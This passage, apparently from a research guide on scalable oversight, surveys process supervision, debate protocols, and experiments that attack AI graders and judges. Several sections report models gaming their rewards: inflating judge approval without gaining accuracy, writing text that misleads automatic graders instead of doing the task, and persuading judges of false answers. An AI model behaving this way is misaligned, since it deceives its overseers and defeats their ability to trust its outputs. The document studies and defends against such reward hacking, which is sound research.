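| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions to imitate | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, plus a grader trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions, plus a grader trained on people's labels for each step | 14.1% | 3.5% |

In the last two rows, the grader helped choose among 96 solutions to each problem. Feedback on steps made little difference to the final answers but greatly reduced faulty reasoning. The figures for faulty reasoning are rough, since people checked only 200 solutions per setup and sometimes disagreed.

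Graders trained only on final answers agreed with people's labels for the steps 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the final-answer labels they were trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer, and warned that this might not be true outside mathematics.

OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder problems and at a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 800,000 labels for steps in 75,000 solutions. Their grader estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied the probabilities to score the solution, as in the calculation for the 50 studies. When it chose among many solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems. On questions from recent exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with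 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers. But the researchers used the grader only to select solutions and did not test what would happen if a model were trained against its scores.

Process supervision resembles amplification but, unlike the book summaries, isn't a product of it. The model writes all the steps itself and sees the whole problem throughout, so nobody has to split the task. Uesato and colleagues mention amplification and debate only as ways to help people understand the steps they have to judge. Ought did connect the two, arguing that developers should divide long tasks into short ones and supervise each of those, because a model rewarded for results will eventually learn to game the measure of success. It also admitted that training on outcomes had usually won in the history of machine learning.

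Models are now largely trained on outcomes in mathematical reasoning too, with rewards for final answers that software can check. As *VeriGate* (2026) explains, these rewards are hard to hack if the check is trustworthy, but they don't show which steps were useful. A learned grader can score every step, but it may be biased, and the model can learn to exploit it. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such a grader may reward reasoning that is fluent but wrong.

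The remedy proposed there is to use step scores only for comparisons. For example, if two wrong solutions have average step scores of 0.9 and 0.7, subtracting their mean leaves 0.1 and −0.1. The better attempt still gets a higher reward than the worse one, but high step scores no longer raise the average reward for wrong solutions. This method improved results on several mathematics benchmarks, but it works only if the developer knows which final answers are wrong.

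Researchers have also found ways to get feedback on steps without having people label them. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, a system that derives step rewards from labels for final answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a grader rewarded only for judging final results correctly also gets better at judging steps, in both mathematics and agent tasks. This fits what Uesato and colleagues saw in 2022.

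So a team with an answer key probably shouldn't spend its budget on human labels for steps. Those labels are more valuable for work such as the iron review, which has no answer key to train a grader on. But the evidence for process supervision comes mainly from mathematics, and in 2023 OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* described the method's usefulness in other fields as unknown.

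### Models that split their own work

Researchers have returned to splitting as a way to make models more capable. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long input outside the model and let the model write code to search it, cut it up and call itself on the pieces. The method handled inputs more than ten times longer than the model could normally read. With GPT-5, the median improvement across the benchmarks was 26% over a method that compresses the input and 13% over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at a comparable cost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests the same approach for auditing a large codebase.

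These systems divide a question much as amplification does, but they do it to process long inputs, and no person takes part. Unlike amplification, they also keep splitting questions after training.

Splitting a task into recursive calls could be useful for oversight, because each call is a small question whose answer a person could check. But a model may split the task in a way that works for it and makes little sense to a reader. In the version that *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies, each call sees only its own subproblem and passes back only its answer. A call that misreads its subproblem for lack of context can therefore return a confident answer, and the model that receives it has no sign that anything went wrong. A team that wants to rely on these calls for oversight should save all of them and test whether people can find errors planted in them.

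Developers also divide work among several agents, as Anthropic does in its code reviewer. Errors build up across agents just as they do across the parts of a review, unless something reliable checks the pieces, as Lean does for formal proofs.

### Judgements that depend on the whole

The main objection to splitting a task is that some judgements can't be made in pieces. One of Ought's false claims was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", so a judge who saw only those words could reasonably accept the claim. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Hints of this were scattered through the review, such as a mention that one of them had graduated from college, and no short quotation could replace them.

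More context would have solved that problem, since a film review takes only a few minutes to read. Wu and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a novel builds up love or resentment through many small details. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so every chapter summary can be accurate while the book summary misses the main theme. A research report can mislead in a similar way if every section is accurate but each debatable choice favours the same conclusion, and checking each section more carefully would not reveal the pattern.

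Many errors are local, and checking the parts still catches those. For example, the book-summary model reported a marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* when a man had asked for the heroine's hand for a dance. Anyone who checked that summary against the chapter would have spotted the mistake. The same check would catch a wrong figure or an invented quotation. Once other people have dealt with these errors, the person who reads the whole can concentrate on what the parts leave out.

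However, a team shouldn't treat approval of each part as approval of the whole. For example, in METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, passed automated scoring on 38% of the software tasks. This figure overstated how much of its code was ready to use, because a project's maintainers also need adequate tests, documentation and readable code.

The team can measure this gap in its own work by planting two kinds of error. In the iron review, it could change a number in one study's results and, separately, leave out several studies that found no benefit. If checkers usually catch the altered number but never notice the missing studies, the team needs someone to repeat the literature search, and more people checking the parts won't help.

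## Using the protocols to test models and graders

A team can test AI systems much as it tests human checkers with planted errors. It can have models debate each other and compare how well they do, or have a model try to get wrong answers past a grader. Neither test needs a guarantee, because each only measures how particular models behave on particular questions.

### How much better the truth pays

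Researchers usually score a protocol by how often the judge ends up right. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that a protocol with no oversight can do well on this measure. On a sample of school mathematics questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge that believed whatever the model told it would be right equally often, even though it would also believe a lie.

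Their alternative is the agent score difference, the reward an AI earns by arguing for the true answer minus the reward it earns by arguing for a false one. Measuring it takes two separate sessions. In one, the AI argues for the true answer, and the judge then gives that answer probability *t*. In the other, the AI argues for the false answer, and the judge then gives that one probability *f*. The score is log *t* − log *f*.

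In the budget example, suppose Alice argues for the true total and the finance officer ends up 80% sure of it. In a second session, with an officer who missed the first, she argues for a false total, and the officer ends up 60% sure of that. (The two percentages come from different sessions, so they need not add up to 100.) The agent score difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or 0.29, so Alice scores slightly higher when she argues for the true total. A judge who believes everything gives 100% both times, and the difference is zero.

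If Bob, who is as skilled as Alice, argues for the other total at the same time, the officer hears the same two cases whichever side Alice takes. An officer who ends up 80% sure of the true total must then be 20% sure of the false one, and the score rises to ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, or 1.39.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as the agents. They reported a variant of the score that equals twice the difference between the two probabilities, so its maximum is 2 and Alice's solo sessions would score 0.4.

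| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone, with the AI rewarded for matching the judge's own answer | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, where the judge can also ask questions (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debaters gained about 70 percentage points of the judge's belief by telling the truth, while consultants gained at most 18. The judge did just seven to nine points better with debate than unaided, and this result is only suggestive because the test used 100 questions and one judge. The judge was easier to mislead after questioning the AI than after reading a single argument.

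The models that lied in this test did so because a prompt told them to, and a model that lies without being told to may do it differently. The scores are also averages. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too, since a single successful lie can matter if it lets dangerous code through.

### Ranking models by their debates

A team can also use debate to test models by keeping the judge fixed and varying the debaters. Cao and Zhao (2025) did this with 50 exam questions and 11 models in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*. One model received the official answer and defended it. The other was told that this answer was wrong and had to propose and defend an alternative. GPT-4o judged each debate after two to five rounds, without being told which answer was official. Every pair of models debated every question twice, swapping roles, for a total of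 5,500 debates.

Cao and Zhao wanted a test that models could not pass by memorising the questions. To check whether their debate-based test met this goal, they trained a small Llama model on the test questions. Its accuracy on them rose from 50% to 82%, but it won only 46% of its debates against the original version. This is good evidence that memorised answers didn't help in debate. The evidence that memorising made the model worse at debating is weak. Against the strongest debater, its win rate when attacking the official answer fell from 12% to 6%, or from six debates out of 50 to three.

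Six of seven judges ranked four debaters in the same order, although weaker judges separated them less clearly. GPT-4o mini gave the best debater 233 wins and the worst 61, while Llama 3.1 8B gave them 167 and 127. The seventh judge, Mistral 7B, repeatedly failed to give verdicts in the required format, and the software counted each failure as a win for the official answer.

In half of its debates of this kind, a model can win only by talking the judge out of the official answer, which is nearly always correct. Cao and Zhao conclude that these debates could measure even superintelligent models, since there is no maximum score to reach, but that would follow only if a model had to be right to win. Suppose one model wins 80% of its debates when defending the official answer and 40% when attacking it, and another wins 60% in both roles. They tie on total wins, although the second is much better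 at persuading this judge of falsehoods. Publishing the two rates separately would show the difference without any new debates.

### Knowledge or persuasiveness

Debate scores partly reflect knowledge and partly persuasiveness. In Cao and Zhao's tournament, the models that scored well on ordinary exam questions mostly won more debates, and most models' debate rankings were within two places of their exam rankings. Other studies show how far persuasiveness can diverge from other qualities.

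Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, staged 192 debates on British politics between 13 students and nine AI set-ups. Crowdworkers who compared excerpts found all nine AI debaters more persuasive than every student. A second ranking used formal rules, under which a debater loses by conceding or withdrawing its main claim. A student came first in this ranking, students took five of the top ten places, and the most persuasive AI came 13th.

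Robinson and colleagues see this as a gap between rhetoric and logic. However, each AI decided for itself whether it had conceded, so the formal ranking may partly reward refusing to concede. The study gives stronger evidence that persuasiveness is separate from logic than it does that students reason better than AI.

A model's own opinions also affect its score. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 questions with no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas. The models won more often when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand. Yet when another AI compared the arguments directly, it rated those for the opposite side as better, especially for clarity and relevance. The models may have won more often because the debate judge shared their opinions. Speaking second was also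 a significant advantage when the models took turns. A fair ranking therefore requires every model to argue both sides and to speak both first and second.

The choice of opponents also affects how well these protocols test a model. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) warns that an adversarial format doesn't guarantee enough pressure for an accurate benchmark, and it used critics of several sizes and model families in its own test.

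*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) separates winning from being useful by scoring the same kind of tournament with two ratings. The persuasion rating goes up when a debater wins. The truth rating belongs to a pair of debaters and goes up when the judge reaches the right answer. A team choosing debaters to help its labellers should use the truth rating.

The truth rating requires an answer key, and a team with an answer key can measure a model's knowledge more easily by asking it the questions directly. Debates are worth the extra effort when the team wants to find out whether a model can defend a right answer under attack, whether it can find the flaw in a wrong one, or how easily it can mislead a particular judge. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses the structure of debate to rank models without an answer key. Such a ranking would be most valuable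 on questions whose answers people can't check, but nobody could then confirm that the higher-ranked models are more often right.

### Testing judges on debate speeches

Researchers have also used debates to test the judges. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 speeches from one to five. Fifteen people had already rated each speech. Models with at least seven billion parameters generally ranked the speeches much as people did, but strong models gave lower scores than people. Qwen-72B gave the speeches written by GPT-2, an early language model, an average of about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. A pass mark that works for human raters may therefore not work for an AI judge.

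The raters in this benchmark scored whether a speech was a good opening speech for its side, so a judge can agree with them perfectly and still be unable to tell when a speech is false. The five strong judges that Sternlicht and colleagues tested also preferred speeches by GPT-4.1 to those by expert human debaters, but no people rated the new speeches to confirm this.

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) reports a test closer to what oversight needs. One AI gave a true answer, another argued hard for a false one, and a third, the judge, chose between them. With small open models, the judge sometimes chose the false answer, often with high confidence. The paper's measure gives more weight to confident mistakes, which suits any use that relies on the judge's stated confidence.

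### Attacking a grader on purpose

Before using a judge in training, a team can find out how easily a model learns to fool it, as Alice and Bob did in the debate training runs. Deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses is called red-teaming, and for a grader it works like this:

1. Fix the grader, including its prompt and its pass mark.
2. Collect questions with known answers. Never show those answers to the grader or use them as a reward.
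3. Record how many of the model's answers are right and how many the grader approves.
4. Let the model optimise against the grader. A cheap version samples 16 answers to each question and keeps the one the grader likes best. A stronger version trains the model with the grader's verdicts as the reward.
5. Plot approval against accuracy as the pressure increases. If approval rises and accuracy doesn't, the model is learning to fool the grader.
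6. Repeat the run with the true answers as the reward. If accuracy doesn't rise in this run either, the grader may not be to blame for its failure to rise in the other.

When a judge works with a critic, the team should try to make the judge reject right answers as well as accept wrong ones, since a critic can also learn to cause false rejections.

The questions have to be hard enough that the model gets many of them wrong. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly, and the grader approves 19 of those answers and 72 of the 80 wrong ones. The approval rate is 91%, 71 points above the model's accuracy. If the model had answered 90 correctly, that gap could not exceed ten points, even if the grader approved everything.

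### Answers that became more convincing

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, July 2026) followed a procedure like this. A Qwen3 model with four billion parameters answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was then trained to prefer those it had approved. Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by stopping it from reasoning step by step.

Approval rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the reward came from the true answers instead, approval did not inflate and accuracy rose by about three points. Other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers. The share accepted rose from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge and from 57% to 77% for a much larger Qwen3 judge. A panel of three model families whose approval had to be unanimous still accepted 55%. When Zhou used such a panel as the reward, its approval of wrong answers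 rose from 41% to 73%.

The judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before assessing the model's, compared with 72% when Zhou merely told it to recompute the solution. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems itself. On programming problems, the same requirement helped larger judges but made the smallest one slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. So this requirement helps least when the grader can't do the task, which is the case that scalable oversight is meant for.

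The programming test also showed how much a team can learn without training a model. A small Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each problem and picked the one it judged best. This increased the gap between the share of programs it approved and the lower share that passed their tests from 20 to 59 points, while the share that passed barely changed.

### What sets the pace

The speed of judge hacking could depend on the difference in ability between judge and model, or on the judge's own quality. In October 2026, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* compared the two explanations. The study trained two small models against various judges, in 12 pairings. These are five of them, all with the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters:

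| Judge | Answers approved | Answers correct | Wrong answers approved late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 47% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 76% |

None of the 12 pairings raised average accuracy by more than four points at any stage. When the reward was based on the true answers, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so its lack of progress in the pairings was due to the judges. The smaller model made no clear gain even with that reward, so we can't infer much about the judges from its flat accuracy. The cases where accuracy fell are more informative.

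Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less (a correlation of −0.69). Size alone did not predict this well, as the three judges with seven or eight billion parameters show. A team should therefore choose its grader by testing how well each candidate resists attack.

The evidence goes against the idea that a judge's lead in ability over its model determines how long it lasts. A judge with a large lead gave way after about 26 training steps, when it should have outlasted a judge with a smaller lead over a better model, which gave way after 90. Still, 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. In 11 of them the judge was at least as large as the model, and in the other it solved about as many problems as the model did, so the results don't show what happens when the judge is clearly weaker.

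### When the second judge is fooled as well

Many tasks have no answer key, so a team may want to use a stronger AI judge instead, as Kenton and colleagues suggested. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) showed how this can go wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained small judges to imitate a large one, gpt-oss-120b, and used the small judges to train models on everyday requests such as writing essays. The large judge scored the results but was not used to train these models.

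Some small judges gave a score without reasoning first. Models trained on their scores earned almost perfect scores from them, while the large judge's scores fell, which is the usual sign of hacking. Other small judges reasoned before scoring. The large judge's scores rose too when models were trained with these judges, so training looked like a success.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that a Llama model with eight billion parameters had stopped doing what users asked. In all of the more than 100 examples they inspected, it wrote text that misled automatic graders about the quality of its response. Rewriting the large judge's instructions several times did not stop this. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same model won about 90% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

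Ordinary tests of the judges did not predict their effects in training. On a fixed set of answers, a direct judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with the large judge slightly more than a reasoning judge with four billion did (87.8 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet training with the two judges led to opposite results. Auditing a judge on answers the model has already written therefore can't replace attacking the judge.

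### Reading a clean result

If approval and accuracy stay close together throughout the attack, the grader has withstood that much pressure from that model on those tasks. The value of this result depends on the details of the attack.

Whether a run finds a weakness depends partly on chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, three of five runs ended in hacking and two showed none. If each run has a 60% chance of finding a weakness, a single run will miss it 40% of the time, but three independent runs will all miss it only about 6% of the time.

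A test also has to run long enough for an attack to develop. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the large judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before the deceptive strategy took off, so a test that ended at step 500 would have missed it. Their full runs took about 120 hours on 64 graphics processors, which is more computing than many teams can devote to a test. A report that a test found no such strategy should therefore state how long the attack ran.

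A grader that withstands one method of attack may fail against another, because different methods can lead to different answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes optimising a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. A grader that withstands best-of-16 selection, for example, has not yet been tested against a model that learns from each attempt.

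A clean result on mathematics is also weak evidence about research reports or advice, where a grader has no single correct answer to compare against. Zhou's remedy and the plot of approval against accuracy both require a final answer that software can match. For tasks without one, the team should have people read a sample of the answers that the grader scores highest, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered what their model was doing.

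## Designing experiments whose negative results are informative

A test that finds no weakness in a grader may only show that the attack was weak, and negative results from experiments on the protocols are similarly ambiguous. If judges do no better with debate, the protocol may be at fault, or the debaters may have been too weak to make good arguments, the judges too weak to follow them, or the sample too small to reveal a gain. A good design rules out as many of the last three explanations as possible before anyone sees the results.

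### Deciding what each result would mean

The team should start by naming the assumption it wants to test. "Does debate work?" is too broad, because a "no" could have a dozen causes. A narrower question is whether a critic can get a weaker judge to recognise real errors. To test this, a team could plant errors in 200 programs, add 200 sound ones, and write down in advance how it would interpret each result:

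| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The judge alone already rejects nearly all the faulty programs | The task is too easy to test the critic |
| The critic misses most of the errors | The critic is too weak, and we learn nothing about the judge |
| The critic names the errors and the judge approves the programs anyway | The judge is the obstacle |
| The judge rejects more faulty programs, and just as many more sound ones | The critic sways the judge whatever the truth |
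| The judge rejects more faulty programs and few extra sound ones | The assumption holds for this critic and judge |

The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained on true answers could spot errors but was slow to learn to convince the judge, so a weak critic was not the main obstacle.

The judge should also give a verdict before reading the debate. As Carro and colleagues point out, an AI judge may have seen the question in training, and a human judge may already know the answer. A high score after the debate would then be weak evidence that the protocol works.

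### Controls and baselines

A positive control is a test that must succeed if the set-up works. To test a judge, the team can give it a critique that plainly states an error planted in a program. If the judge still approves the program, better debaters are unlikely to help. For a training experiment, the control can be a run that uses the true answers as the reward.

A null control is a comparison in which there is no real difference to find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, so any measured difference between them must be noise.

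The team also needs several baselines, because each one answers a different question:

| Baseline | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | Whether the protocol adds anything |
| The judge hears a one-sided case | Whether an opponent adds anything |
| A second independent answer, or more thinking time, at the same cost | Whether the gain is more than the effect of extra computation |
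| Training on the true answers | How much room for improvement there was |

People often leave out the third baseline, but Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate between models improved reasoning no more than a majority vote over the same number of responses. The fourth baseline shows whether a null result was inevitable. Kenton and colleagues had 4.7 percentage points of room for improvement. If they had had only half a point, no protocol could have shown a worthwhile gain.

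Each baseline should be designed as carefully as the protocol. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that the AI judge in an earlier comparison believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so consultancy had little chance of doing well. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained a better-calibrated judge and added more consultancy baselines. Debate still did better than consultancy, which is stronger evidence than the original comparison.

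### The capability gap and the amount of pressure

The team should measure the capability gap on the task itself, since a model's size or general rating may not reflect its skill at that task. One measure is how often the judge solves the problems unaided. Another, from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, is how much better the critic classifies answers than the judge does alone. If the critic is no better, a null result is unsurprising and is little evidence about pairings where the critic is better.

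The experiment should also vary how hard the models optimise for the judge's approval. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, the main benefit of debate appeared only as training went on, so a test of untrained models would have missed it.

### How many questions are enough

The number of questions should depend on the smallest gain that would be worth having. Suppose that a judge is right 70% of the time alone, and the team wants to be able to detect a rise to 75% with debate. If each condition uses its own questions, and the team uses the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs

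*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250 questions.

The 0.84 stands for 80% power, meaning that if the true gain is five points, the team will find a significant difference four times out of five. With 300 questions per condition, the team could detect only gains of about ten points or more this reliably, and would miss a five-point gain about 72% of the time.

Using the same questions in both conditions takes fewer questions than using a separate set for each. Only questions answered correctly in exactly one condition help to show which is better. By the method in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), the number of questions needed is about 7.85*d* / δ², where *d* is the share answered correctly in exactly one condition and δ is the gain. If *d* is 20%, detecting a five-point gain takes about 630 questions. If errors in the two conditions were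 unrelated, *d* would be 40% and the team would need about 1,250, which is still half the total for two separate sets.

The team can't choose *d* but can estimate it in a pilot. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing language models for fairness, deals with not knowing *d* by stating the detectable effect for a range of values before collecting data. When the judges are people, different people should judge the same question in each condition, because a judge who has just read a debate can't forget it before judging the question again.

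All these figures assume independent questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the margin of error three times as large, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. This matters for debate research, which often uses several questions about the same story.

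Repeating a few tasks many times has the same weakness. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), 13 repetitions of 36 tasks produced 468 pairs of results per model. Because results on the same task were similar, those pairs gave only as much information as about 38 to 195 independent pairs, depending on the model and the measure.

Sampling each question repeatedly helps when a model's answers vary a lot between attempts. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Sampling more than ten would help little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

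A training experiment also needs several training runs. A thousand questions can measure one trained model's accuracy precisely, but another run with a different random seed may produce a different result.

### A failed attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe the first attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to handle obfuscated arguments. They used multiple-choice questions about long stories, and each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover split claims into subclaims, and the estimator gave each one a probability. When a subclaim was simple enough, a larger model checked it several times, and the majority verdict counted as the truth.

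The estimator trained after every round of debates to bring its probabilities closer to these verdicts. The prover trained after every fifth round, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends giving the two debaters different roles, using explicit probabilities, and updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. The setup followed this advice, so we can't blame the failure on ignoring it.

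Neither the prover nor the estimator clearly learned anything. With one-billion-parameter Llama models, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's KL divergence, a measure of how far its output probabilities had moved from those of the starting model, stayed almost flat. The three- and eight-billion-parameter models did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had the story in its prompt.

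Guan and Hou conclude that the failures are "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity", meaning that rewards which favour honesty in theory don't lead models to learn honesty through ordinary training. But the limitations they list include small models, limited computing power, shallow debates and no direct training in writing good subclaims. They also say that a larger experiment might better test obfuscation, which theirs didn't measure.

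The limitations are more convincing than the conclusion. With at most 100 rounds and an update every fifth round, the one-billion-parameter prover received no more than 20 updates, all under a penalty for changing. We can't learn where the incentives lead from a model that has hardly changed. Guan and Hou themselves say a prover with no training would probably have behaved much the same. Their claim that the agents converged on strategies that exploit the estimator is therefore also hard to accept.

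They may be right in a narrower sense. If the subclaims are incoherent and the verdicts on them are noisy, the prover can learn little from its reward, however good the incentives are in theory. That is an obstacle to training this protocol, but better models or less noisy verdicts might remove it, so it isn't evidence of a permanent mismatch.

Guan and Hou describe two baselines, direct answering and ordinary debate, but report no results for either. If ordinary debate had worked with the same models and budget, suspicion would have fallen on the prover-estimator protocol. If it had failed too, the models or the training would have been more likely causes. Four further controls would have narrowed things down:

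| What happened | Control | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The prover hardly changed | Use the same training code to reward the prover simply for answering the questions correctly | If accuracy rises, the code works and the debate reward is the likely problem. If not, the model is too weak or had too few updates |
| The estimator stayed at about 60% | Train it on a fixed set of clear subclaims with known answers | If it learns, the prover's subclaims are the likely problem. If not, it is too weak for its role |
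| The subclaims did not fit together | Have a much stronger model play the prover | If the estimator improves, the protocol needs better provers. If not, and the estimator passed its own control, the protocol becomes the main suspect |
| The final verdicts were noisy | End on subclaims that software can check, such as whether the story contains a quotation | If learning starts, noise was hiding the signal |

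One part of Guan and Hou's work worth copying is a table that matches each assumption of the theory with something the experiment measured. For example, the theory assumes that each player responds well to the other, and they looked for this in the prover's reward and KL divergence. One match is poor, because they judged the stability of an argument by whether its subclaims were related to the main claim. A chain of 20 closely related steps would pass that test and still be unstable, because small doubts about each step add up.

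The other is their plan for a better experiment, which tackles the parts in order:

1. Make the final verdicts reliable, using subclaims that software can check.
2. Measure how coherent the prover's subclaims are before any training, and keep a clean set.
3. Train the estimator alone on that set until its probabilities are accurate.
4. Keep the estimator fixed, and compare free-form subclaims with a few permitted types, such as "this passage contradicts that one".
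5. Train the two together, with many estimator updates for each prover update.
6. Only then test the protocol on arguments with hidden flaws.

Each stage is a positive control for the next, so a failure points to the part that needs work. The early stages also take the least time. The eight-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 rounds, but an afternoon of prompting could have shown that the subclaims were incoherent. A team that adopts the plan should set a pass mark for each stage before it starts.

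### Testing a protocol with best-of-N first

Best-of-N selection, the cheap way to attack a grader, can also put a whole protocol under pressure. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used it to test debates in which a critic always attacks a proposed solution. They sampled many solutions to each question and many critiques of each solution, and recorded how likely a weaker judge thought the solution was to be right after each critique. These invented scores show how the selection works:

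| | Judge's score after each of three critiques | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Wrong solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.2 |

The wrong solution has the higher average and wins with an ordinary critic, but the right solution wins with a critic that always uses its most damaging critique. The researchers could increase the pressure on either player separately by choosing among more solutions or more critiques. At each level of pressure, they measured how often the winning solution was right.

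The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions covered competitive programming, formal proofs and ARC-AGI puzzles. Sonnet usually got them wrong but sometimes got them right, which left room for accuracy to rise.

This design includes a positive control. As the proposer had more solutions to choose from, its win rate rose by more than 20 points. On the programming questions with no critic, accuracy fell as the win rate rose, so the proposer was hacking the judge. The selection pressure was strong enough to cause the problem that debate is meant to solve, but we don't know whether the pressure in Guan and Hou's training was.

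Adding a critic countered the hacking on programming and proofs. A rebuttal from the proposer then raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. To test whether the extra text alone explained these gains, the researchers gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on proofs.

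Choosing stronger critiques made no clear difference to accuracy, but the researchers explain why they could have missed a small benefit. Selecting more strictly from a fixed pool leaves fewer critiques, so the estimates get noisier as the expected effect grows. The effect of stronger critics also varied by question. They helped on five of the ten programming questions because they were better at finding an input on which the program failed. On one question where stronger critics hurt, even the strongest could not find such an input.

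A later comment on the work reports that averaging the judge's scores across the extra critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest critique mostly did not. Without that comparison, a team might attribute the gain from averaging to the contest between the players.

Arcadia Alignment considers a positive result with best-of-N necessary, but not sufficient, for training to work. It is clearly not sufficient, because selection can only find answers that the model already gives, whereas training can teach the model a new trick that fools the judge on every question. Whether it is necessary is less certain, because training can also teach a critic new skills. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, only critics that learned alongside the solver helped. So a team that gets a null result with best-of-N should first change the protocol or try harder questions. A null result is a good reason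 to delay an expensive training run, but it doesn't prove that the run would fail.

Best-of-N can also be expensive. With 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each and 20 rebuttals to each critique, one question takes about 52,500 model calls and costs about $500, while a small training run can cost half that. Leaving out the rebuttals cuts the number of calls by about 95%, which would lower the cost to roughly $25 a question. Best-of-N makes most sense for expensive models that a team can't train itself.

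### Image debates with near-perfect players

Researchers can also make sure the players aren't too weak by replacing them with a search program. In 2018 Irving and colleagues tested debate with a judge that had to classify an image after seeing only a few pixels. In a later version, researchers divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four. In consultancy, one agent named a class, such as "7", and chose all four cells to support it. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four to undermine the claim. The agents searched for the choices that would most influence the judge, so nobody could attribute a null result to poor debating skills.

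To vary the pressure, the researchers used quantilization, in which an agent ranks its options and picks one at random from the top *k*. When *k* is 1, it plays its best move, and when *k* covers every option, it plays at random. They began with a judge trained on randomly chosen cells. The next table shows how often the agent named the correct class, except for the last column, which shows the judge's accuracy when a helpful program chose the cells.

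| Images | Random play | Consultancy at full strength | Debate at full strength | Most helpful cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Digits with simple cues removed | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% | 99.7% |
| Clothing with simple cues removed | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% | 96.8% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.2% |

The last column is a positive control. It shows that four cells contain enough information for the judge to do very well, so the task wasn't impossible.

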